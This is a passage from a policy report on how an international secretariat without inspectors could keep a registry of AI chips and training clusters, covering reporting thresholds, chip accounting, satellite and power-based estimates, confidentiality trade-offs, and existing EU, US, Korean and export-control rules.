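Exporters could report their shipments, and customs records would provide a second source. Neither would cover chips that stay in the country where their maker sold them. Exporters also know more about the buyer than about the final user, who may be several sales away.

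Cloud companies know who rents their chips and how much computing each customer uses. Sastry and colleagues note that outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the data centres that can train large models. But each company sees only its own part of a customer's work. If a developer rented 11,000 chips from each of three companies for 100 days, the combined run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but each company would see only a third of it. The developer would therefore have to report the total, and the registry could use the cloud companies' figures to check whether anything had been left out.

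Owners know where their clusters are and what they use them for, but they also have the most reason to hide this information. Behrens and colleagues would require reports from any owner whose clusters are located or operating in a member state, including foreign companies, which a government might otherwise leave out of its national total.

Governments can compel companies to report, and they are the only possible source for military clusters. They can also alter the figures before sending them to the secretariat. Direct reporting by companies would give governments less chance to alter the data, but many governments would refuse to let their companies send sensitive data abroad. The most realistic arrangement is probably for companies to report to a national office that forwards the data. The secretariat should get each important fact from two sources where it can, such as the seller and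 the buyer of the same chips, ideally in different countries.

### Sales, rentals and scrap

Chips change hands often, so a registry that recorded only the first sale would soon be wrong. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 chips to a server maker, which sells them to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. If the last three companies each report 1,000 chips, the registry might count 3,000. Including serial numbers in the reports solves this, because the secretariat can see that all three reports refer to the same chips.

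The buyer should confirm every sale, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips that it still had. Belfield would hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give every owner a reason to record its sales promptly and to be careful about who it sells to.

Serial numbers are only useful if people cannot remove or copy them. Sastry and colleagues mention that tiny physical differences between chips could serve as a fingerprint. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes putting a cryptographic identifier in the chip's hardware or linking one to its built-in software. A registry could start with ordinary serial numbers while engineers develop identifiers that are harder to remove or copy.

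With this information the secretariat could keep an account of each country's chips, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Suppose a country starts the year with 80,000 chips, receives 30,000, sends 5,000 abroad and scraps 2,000. It should end the year with 103,000. If its own report lists only 95,000, then 8,000 are unexplained. They might be in a hidden cluster, in storage or in clusters below the threshold, or a report might be late. The secretariat could then ask the country about those 8,000 chips.

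A government could easily hide 8,000 working chips by reporting them as scrapped, and its account would still balance. The MIRI draft therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working until its technical body has certified their destruction, and it forbids the sale of their parts without permission. A secretariat that could not send anyone to watch the destruction would have to rely on certificates from recycling companies, which are weaker evidence.

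Compute rentals are the hardest to record because some last only a few hours. The registry could record only customers whose total use passes a threshold. Cloud companies would keep the rest of their records in case the secretariat had questions.

A refundable deposit could also encourage owners to keep their records up to date. A chip maker might pay the registry 5 per cent of each chip's price, which the registry would return in instalments to the recorded owner. At the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft (about $500,000 for sixteen H100s), the deposit on 33,000 chips would be about $52 million. This is enough to make a company file its forms, but it would hardly deter a government willing to spend $1 billion on chips for a secret cluster.

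The registry also has to set how often its figures must be updated. The MIRI draft requires an updated list at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. But 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ run in about 33 days on the assumptions above, so a new cluster could train a model between two updates. More frequent updates would help, but they would create more work and more errors. Advance notice of large runs would help more, if governments were willing to give it.

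### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better chips affect a threshold differently depending on whether it counts chips or FLOP per second. If a new chip were four times as fast as an H100, the 10²⁶ run would need about 8,300 chips instead of 33,000. A threshold of 10,000 chips would miss this cluster, while a threshold in FLOP per second would still catch it. But computing gets cheaper every year, so more owners would pass a threshold in FLOP per second. The rule might eventually cover ordinary businesses, one of the economic objections Sastry and colleagues discuss.

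As training methods become more efficient, models of a given ability can fall below a fixed threshold in total FLOP. The MIRI draft uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At this rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. Training it in 100 days would then take only 1,200 H100s.

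If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every six months, their pace in early 2024, a registry meant to list only the most advanced models would have to raise its threshold from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years. A registry meant to track every model with today's abilities would have to lower its threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period, nearly 150 times below the raised one.

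Both rates are estimates from research published in 2024, and either could change. A single discovery can also move the threshold suddenly. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the registry is for. Governments that worry about falling behind a rival care most about the largest runs, and a rising threshold keeps the list short. Governments that worry about dangerous abilities need a falling threshold, which brings in more developers each year and would eventually become unworkable. The MIRI draft estimates that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A falling threshold also makes checking harder, since *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* finds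 that inspectors would have to sample more chips to detect a run that produces the same ability.

Some computing falls outside a simple definition of a training run. After the first long stage of training, called pre-training, developers often train a model further on particular skills, which is called post-training. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for post-training, the total is above 10²⁶ but each stage is below it. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training existing models, because many of them are public and nobody can withdraw them.

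A threshold for training runs also does not cover inference. The same 33,000 chips could spend 100 days running a finished model and perform 10²⁶ FLOP without appearing in a register of training runs. This matters more now that some models give better answers when they use more compute per question. A register of clusters would show how much inference a country could do, but not what the clusters were being used for.

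### What an updating rule would need

The secretariat needs a way to change the threshold without a new treaty each time. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change, so the old threshold would return if they disagreed.

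A body with limited powers could not impose even a temporary change to the threshold. It could publish a recommended threshold every year, and members could agree in advance to use it unless a certain number of them objected. If the old threshold instead stayed in place whenever members disagreed, a government that benefits from an outdated rule could keep it just by refusing to discuss a change.

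The rule should state whether the threshold follows the largest runs or a fixed level of ability, and which data the secretariat will use. A natural source would be the annual report that Behrens and colleagues propose, which would include figures for the world's total compute and a projection of its growth. Companies would also need a few months' notice of any change.

Another option is to list, say, the fifty largest clusters in the world. This rule would never go out of date, but an owner could not know whether its cluster was in the top fifty without seeing other owners' figures. The secretariat could solve this by publishing the size of the fiftieth cluster on last year's list as this year's threshold.

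Whatever rule members choose, the registry should keep the original figures for each type of chip, not just whether a cluster was above or below the threshold. The secretariat can then recalculate old entries whenever the threshold changes. Without those figures, a jump in reported clusters might mean that a country had built more or only that the definition had changed.

### Who may see the records?

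A public registry would be the most useful to researchers, journalists and small countries, who could help find mistakes in it. The IAEA provides a precedent by publishing the locations of nuclear power reactors. But Sastry and colleagues observe that cloud companies reveal little about the location and capacity of their large data centres, partly for security. Publishing the size of individual training runs would also show competitors how much they would have to spend to match a model.

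Members could instead share the details only with one another. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, exchanging the coordinates and site plans of their weapons under a classified agreement. However, sharing is much simpler between two parties than among a hundred, and each additional member could leak the details. The MIRI draft would give information on declared training runs to the United States and China, which may be practical, but other members would have less reason to trust the result.

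A third possibility is to seal some of the records. A government could list its clusters, use a standard mathematical function to turn the list into a short code, and send the code to the secretariat. The code would not reveal the list, but it would no longer match if the government later changed a single entry. If another member raised a serious concern, the government could show the original list and prove that it was unchanged since it sent the code. This protects secrets well, but a sealed list does not reassure anyone until the government opens it, and the secretariat could not force it to do so.

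Access could vary by field. National totals could be public, members could see the approximate location and capacity of each large cluster, and governments could seal the serial numbers. A rival could then compare a country's total with its chip purchases and look for its largest sites by satellite, but it would still not know which models the country was training.

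## What could a secretariat without inspectors do with the reports?

If a country's report leaves 8,000 chips unaccounted for, a secretariat without inspectors can write to the government, compare the figures with evidence from elsewhere and tell the other members what it finds, but it cannot send anyone to look for the chips. Whether this achieves much depends on how members set up the secretariat and on how accurate the outside evidence is.

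### Eight small powers

The secretariat's most basic power is to receive reports on a common form by a fixed date. Even this is useful, because the secretariat builds up a series of figures that each government supplied itself. A government that declares 60,000 chips one year and 40,000 the next has to explain the difference.

If the secretariat can publish the reports, outsiders such as an electricity company or a chip analyst can correct them. Publication also gives every member the same numbers. Otherwise, only states with good intelligence services would learn much about the others.

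A third power is to list the members that have not reported. Suppose 60 states join and 25 file reports. The other 35 may have no large clusters or may be hiding some, and the list would not show which. If the rules also require a one-line form from states with nothing to declare, perhaps 30 of the 35 will send it, leaving five on the list. The secretariat should mark late and partial reports separately, because many gaps come from a shortage of officials.

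Any dispute would start with a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence by first requesting clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the clusters or partial penalties. A secretariat with limited powers can take only the first of these steps. The request has a little more force if the secretariat can set a deadline and publish the question, because other members will then notice if the government does not answer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a jointly run US–China secretariat that could also request managed access, meaning a visit on agreed terms that protect sensitive information, though this is still a limited power if the government is free to refuse.

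Publishing its own estimates is probably the most useful thing the secretariat can do, because a country's total will then be discussed even if its government doesn't report it. If the secretariat estimates that a country has 200,000 chips and the true figure is 120,000, a government that does not want to alarm its neighbours has a reason to correct the estimate, but one that wants to look strong may let it stand. The secretariat should collect declarations before it publishes estimates, so that governments can't copy its numbers.

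In a peer review, officials from other member states question the officials who wrote a report. Reviewers who do the same job at home know which figures are hard to collect and which excuses are weak. But governments that expect to be reviewed themselves may go easy on each other, while American and Chinese reviewers might be too harsh on each other. A panel mostly from other countries, working from a draft by the secretariat's staff, would reduce both problems.

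Technical help, such as software, training and a few weeks of a specialist's time, closes reporting gaps caused by a lack of capacity. The secretariat's staff also learn how each country counts its chips, which helps them interpret its later reports.

Finally, the office can propose new thresholds. Members are more likely to act on a proposal that shows how many clusters each option would add to the registry, and in which countries, than on a general call for a review.

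### Staff, money and the right to publish

Such an office could be fairly cheap. Satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Buying images of 200 sites four times a year, at ten square kilometres per site and $300 per square kilometre, would cost $2.4 million a year. Forty staff at an average cost of $200,000 would add $8 million.

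Hiring these people would be harder than paying them. Many people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies that own them, mostly in the United States and China. If the office excluded them, it would lose expertise, but if it hired them, other members would wonder whether they were sharing the files. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A secretariat could similarly give the files on American and Chinese sites to staff from other countries. Staff on short secondments would bring recent knowledge, but someone who expects to return to a ministry or a chip company in two years may hesitate to embarrass it.

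If members paid in proportion to their compute, one or two countries would owe most of the budget and could cripple the office by paying late. Members could prevent this by capping each country's share at, say, 20 per cent, or by paying several years in advance. Interest on the refundable chip deposits described earlier could also help, since $52 million at 4 per cent would earn about $2 million a year. Chip companies might be willing to pay more, but the office would then depend on firms whose declarations it has to question.

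Choosing the head of the office raises a similar problem. If members decide by consensus, any of them can block a candidate who seems too inquisitive. If a majority decides, the United States or China may refuse to deal with the winner. A single term of six or seven years would at least remove the incentive to please governments before the next vote.

The most important rule is the one on who can block publication. If every member must approve each report, or if the country concerned has a veto, embarrassing reports will not be published. Members could instead adopt the World Trade Organization's rule, under which a report takes effect unless every member objects, but few governments would accept that rule for data they consider secret.

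As a compromise, governments could control the figures they submit, while the office publishes estimates from public sources without needing permission. Each country could have 30 days to comment on its estimate, and the office would print the reply beside it. The staff who write the estimates should not see the confidential declarations, or a government could fairly complain that its secret figures had influenced the public ones.

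### Sales, shipments and company accounts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, already does much of this work with public information. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given set of chips. The total was already above 15 million when Epoch AI published the data in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

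A secretariat could add up all the declarations and compare the total with chipmakers' sales. A shortfall could have the same innocent explanations as a gap in one country's account, and the sales figures are uncertain too. The top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for a given chip is usually about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* gives a range of 2 to 3 million, with a best estimate of 2.5 million. If Amazon declared 2.1 million, the secretariat would have no grounds for calling that false.

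Customs records would add the date, quantity and destination of each shipment. They work best for loose chips, because customs may record a server containing AI chips as an ordinary computer. Smuggled chips would not appear in the records. Epoch AI's figures have a similar gap, because Epoch does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

Company accounts can help to show who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners describes using them for Meta. Analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised the share to about 13 per cent.

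The method is less useful for companies that buy other things from the same budget. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and Google's includes data centres for chips it designs itself. Company accounts also show spending but not which country the chips are in, which a registry has to record. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its ownership figures depend heavily on research that analysts choose to make public. A secretariat with a budget could buy the research they don't publish.

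Staff would have to make sure that their sources are independent of one another. For example, Epoch AI avoids using its figure for xAI's chips to check its analysis of xAI's data centres, because it derives the figure from that analysis.

### Power use and satellite images

An AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI data centres, analysts recognise a site by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from this they work out the power available to the computers (IT power). A Google data centre in Omaha had seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the resulting estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure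 in a permit document.

Analysts can make large mistakes when they misidentify equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated its capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Some Amazon buildings have no visible fans but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image taken eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the structures seem to have been close to completion only around August, although Khazna may have meant something different by "complete". A registry that accepted company announcements could therefore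 list capacity that does not exist yet.

Images can also support a company's claim. In January 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at xAI's second Memphis site. By June, a company filing implied about 830 MW for the site's AI servers. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the power supply, so the filing was plausible.

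### A site with 40,000 chips and 100 megawatts

Suppose a government declares 40,000 H100s at a site that draws 100 MW. To check whether the two figures are consistent, the secretariat needs to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the server and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 H100s at xAI's original Colossus site needed 139 MW of IT power, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, the declared chips would need about 56 MW. Cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 per cent, so the whole site should draw between 67 and 78 MW at full load.

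At least 22 MW remains unexplained. If H100s account for all 100 MW, the site has about 51,000 to 60,000 of them, 11,000 to 20,000 more than the government declared.

The government may have an innocent explanation, such as ordinary servers at the same site or the wrong chip type on the form. The filing for Colossus 2 mentions at least 220,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and more than 400 MW, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. With 40,000 of those, the site would draw between 87 and 102 MW, and the declared number of chips would be right. The total computing power would be much higher than declared, though, because each newer chip is more powerful. In its first letter, the office should therefore ask which chips the site uses.

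It also matters where the 100 MW figure came from. If it is a meter reading from the electricity company, the gap is real. But if analysts estimated it from cooling equipment, their figure for IT power would be about 77 MW, and Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only 80 per cent of the time. That would give a range of 55 to 108 MW, or roughly 40,000 to 78,000 H100s, and the declared number is just inside it.

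A match between the two figures would not prove much either. A site that draws 70 MW could have 40,000 chips running at full load, or 60,000 with many of them idle.

### How accurate are the independent estimates?

The table gives the main published estimates and their ranges.

| Quantity | Independent estimate | Comparison or range |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, from cooling equipment | Within a factor of 1.4 for 80 per cent of estimates | 77 to 118 per cent of other available figures |
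| Power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 147 MW | 139 to 190 MW across six sources |
| Power at xAI's Colossus site | 200 to 500 MW | Published figure of 300 MW |
| Total sales of a given AI chip | Varies by maker | Top of the range usually about twice the bottom |
| Share of the world's AI compute in Epoch AI's list of data centres, December 2026 | 46 per cent | 30 to 79 per cent |

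The result for cooling equipment may look better than it should because Epoch AI adjusted its model after comparing it with some of the same reference figures. Estimates could be worse for a new country with different building styles. In China, for example, substations are often indoors.

The bottom row is the most worrying for a registry, because an office could check a declared site fairly well and still know nothing about sites that neither it nor the government has listed. Some of the shortfall is deliberate, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centres and has mostly covered the United States. But Epoch AI also says that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, plus cooling, a 100 MW site could hold more than 50,000 H100s.

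### What outsiders cannot find out

Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking an agreement into four parts: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters are hidden. A violator will choose the part with the weakest checks, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four. If the secretariat had a 60 per cent chance of noticing a hidden cluster and a 5 per cent chance of noticing undeclared work in a known one, it would catch a careful violator about 5 per cent of the time.

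Without site access, the office can make some progress on hidden clusters but very little on the other three parts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information, financial audits and suppliers' records only as supplements, because each is too narrow or too easy to evade. Their six main methods are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The interception devices and sensors have to be on site, and inspectors might also need to check the chips for tampering.

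This is another reason for a weak secretariat to record clusters first. A list of clusters does not cover what the chips are used for, so the office does not have to check their use. If members chose to declare uses, the office could still question an odd declaration, such as Baker and colleagues' example of a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute for weather simulations.

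Whistleblowing would suit a weak office better than the technical methods, since it needs no new equipment. Many people work on a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. The office could run a confidential channel for reports, but Baker and colleagues want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, which would require the government's consent. A government could also limit secret work to a few people it trusts.

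National intelligence agencies may know much more than the office. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. A member could pass on what it knows about a rival, but the office would have trouble checking the information and might look partisan if it published it. Small countries could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, since both have strong reasons to watch each other closely.

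Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. In their low-technology version, inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. In the other version, chips report their own location by answering signals from servers in several parts of the world. The delay in each reply limits how far the chip could be from that server. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away.

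A secretariat could use this method without entering any building, and the method would reveal only a chip's general location. However, it would require new chips or an added processor next to existing chips, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology, but a secretariat without inspectors would not have that access.

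Training spread over many sites can also weaken a threshold. Timing is another problem. Daley points out that if a check detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, other governments learn about the run but get no warning. Annual reports and satellite images will often arrive too late to provide one.

### Why closer checks are harder to accept

More data would solve some of these problems, but governments have good reasons to withhold it. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare any training run above a threshold in advance. Both would continue to develop AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise. To check the declarations, each side might want data on the other's chips, network traffic and workloads. The same data could show how quickly a country can bring its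 compute together, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

The table applies this to four levels of detail in a registry.

| What a government reports | What the office could check | What a rival might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| National total, once a year | Whether it roughly fits chip sales | The approximate size of the country's AI capacity |
| Capacity of each site, every quarter | Whether it fits power use and satellite images | Where the country is building, and how fast |
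| Hourly power use at each site | Whether the site ran at full load for weeks | When a laboratory runs experiments, and how often equipment fails |
| Records of each computing job | Whether any job passed a threshold | How a company trains its models |

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of this conflict between assurance and secrecy. The conflict is easiest to manage when weapons are easy to recognise, as with missile silos. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector who checks for weapons may also learn trade secrets. AI data centres fall in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips can do civilian and military work.

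Daley mainly argues that better technology can make agreement harder. A government that worries about what rivals could infer from its data will provide less of it. The others are then less certain that it is complying and ask for more access, which worries it more. AI systems can find both violations and secrets in limited data. Since governments can store the data, each also has to consider what its rivals' future systems might extract from it.

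Opponents at home can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but politicians choose a standard within that range. Governments would face the same choice with a compute registry. One might accept a 50 per cent chance of noticing a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, while another might insist on 95 per cent.

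The loop may be weaker for a registry of clusters than for the agreement Daley has in mind. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because only declarations of use contain models and algorithms. But governments also learn less about what their rivals are doing from a registry limited to less sensitive data.

### Sealed records, totals and intermediaries

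A government could submit a declaration in which the entry for each site is sealed separately and cannot later be altered. The secretariat could then pick a few entries at random for the government to open. If one entry in ten were false, a sample of five would include at least one false entry about 41 per cent of the time, and a sample of twenty would do so about 88 per cent of the time. The secretariat would still need outside evidence to recognise the false entries, and it could never pick a site that the government had left off the list.

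Reporting only totals protects individual sites, but often less than it seems. If a country's total rises from 400,000 chips to 460,000 in a quarter when satellites show one new data centre opening, a rival can guess where the 60,000 new chips went. Totals also hide errors. A missing cluster of 10,000 chips would be 2.5 per cent of the 400,000 total, too small to notice when estimates of sales are uncertain by a factor of two.

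A third option is for an intermediary to see the details and tell members only whether the figures agree. Baker and colleagues think governments may trust a third party more easily than a rival, but they warn that a third party could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. A computer could do part of the job using Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions.

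Daley proposes a standard for all such arrangements, which he calls filterability. The office should be able to separate the answer it needs from everything else in the data, and the government under examination should be able to check what the office collected, kept and passed on. Staff would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could do this for frontier AI compute against a hostile state. The safeguards would cover only the office's own channels, so foreign intelligence services could still draw conclusions from everything else.

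## Which governments and organisations already collect data on AI compute?

An international office could get some of its figures from existing sources. Several governments already require AI developers or chip sellers to report to them, and the OECD publishes a map of cloud computing. But each collects data for its own purpose, with its own threshold and secrecy rules, so the records are hard to combine.

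### Laws with a threshold for training runs

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold than the American and Korean laws. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and a registry would need a similar updating rule.

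The European Commission has to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, but it must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn a model's name but not how much compute went into it. Developers also have to keep a record of the FLOP, training time and energy they used and hand it over on request, but they don't have to say where the cluster is. The EU AI Act doesn't cover models that never reach the EU market or those built only for military or national security purposes.

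EU officials may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. An international secretariat is not a national regulator, so it would probably need a new legal basis to receive the same information.

The United States briefly had a broader system. Executive Order 14110 required reports to the Department of Commerce on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, and on clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests, and cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that keeps company information confidential unless the government decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

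The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A company with 50,000 H100s at each of three linked sites would have had about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in total but nothing to report, because no single site would have passed the threshold. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

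That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the control applied to the most advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Licence applications would have given officials another record of large models, but the government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

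Two states have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and counts compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers must publish a report on any model above the threshold when they release it, and must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. California exempts the incident reports from its public-records law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety rules and send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

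South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also applies its strictest safety duties to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce their risks and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The state and Korean laws mainly collect what the first section called safety-practice records. A California report shows that a developer considers its model above 10²⁶, but not by how much or which cluster trained it. The European threshold is a tenth of the others, so the Commission should be notified of many models that never appear in the other governments' records.

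### The US rule on remote access to chips

US rules stop companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but until recently these companies could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to sell computing to Chinese customers. The United States acted against this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect while officials are still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026.

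It applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, these companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

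TPP is a measure of a chip's peak speed. It is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition) the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Passing the threshold of 12 million TPP therefore takes 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

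This is much smaller than a cluster for a very large training run. The 33,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. Their combined TPP is about 520 million, more than forty times the threshold. At the same 35 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about twelve years for that run. In 100 days they would reach about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

The threshold also depends on how much compute a data centre rents to Chinese companies, rather than on the data centre's size. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese companies falls below it, while a site with 800 that rents them all to one Chinese company is above it. The licence files will therefore contain much more information about Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres than about the data centres themselves.

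The customer checks could also produce useful records. A chip seller has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the duty covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but is training models for a Chinese company. It also adds together the capacity of sites that operate as one pool, which Executive Order 14110 did not. According to BIS documents, a separate US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China requires licence applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places.

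The part of the new rule closest to a chip registry requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the seller files a monthly report. The report must identify the buyer, the seller and their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). From these reports and the licence applications, BIS should learn about most lawful shipments of advanced US-controlled chips to the five countries. But the report need not include serial numbers, so it would be hard to follow a chip after its first delivery.

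The rule collects no data on chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. It may also be vulnerable to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and that Congress has not passed a bill that would have given BIS clearer authority over it. A secretariat that depended on these files could lose them through a court ruling or a change of president, as it would have lost the reports under Executive Order 14110.

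### Could the United States share this data?

According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to ensure that companies "cannot circumvent" existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The files will be mostly about Chinese companies and the firms that serve them. China would have little reason to trust a registry built on evidence that the United States gathered to restrict China, and companies might tell BIS less if they expected a foreign office to read their answers.

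US export law also keeps licence applications and related reports from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. That leaves some room for sharing, and the same agency has a precedent. BIS collects declarations from American companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections, and the US government uses them in its own declarations to the international inspectorates. The page for PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) also lists newer federal notices, including a request for comments on the nuclear forms that runs until January 2027. In both cases, though, the United States had first joined a treaty and Congress had passed a law to carry it out, and companies knew from the start where their information would go.

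On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that he wanted Washington to provide a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. This is a small request, and easier to grant than a secretariat's would be, since Malaysia wants the names partly to enforce American restrictions.

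The United States might be more willing to release totals, such as the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it licensed for each country every quarter, although even a total can reveal information about a country's only large buyer.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

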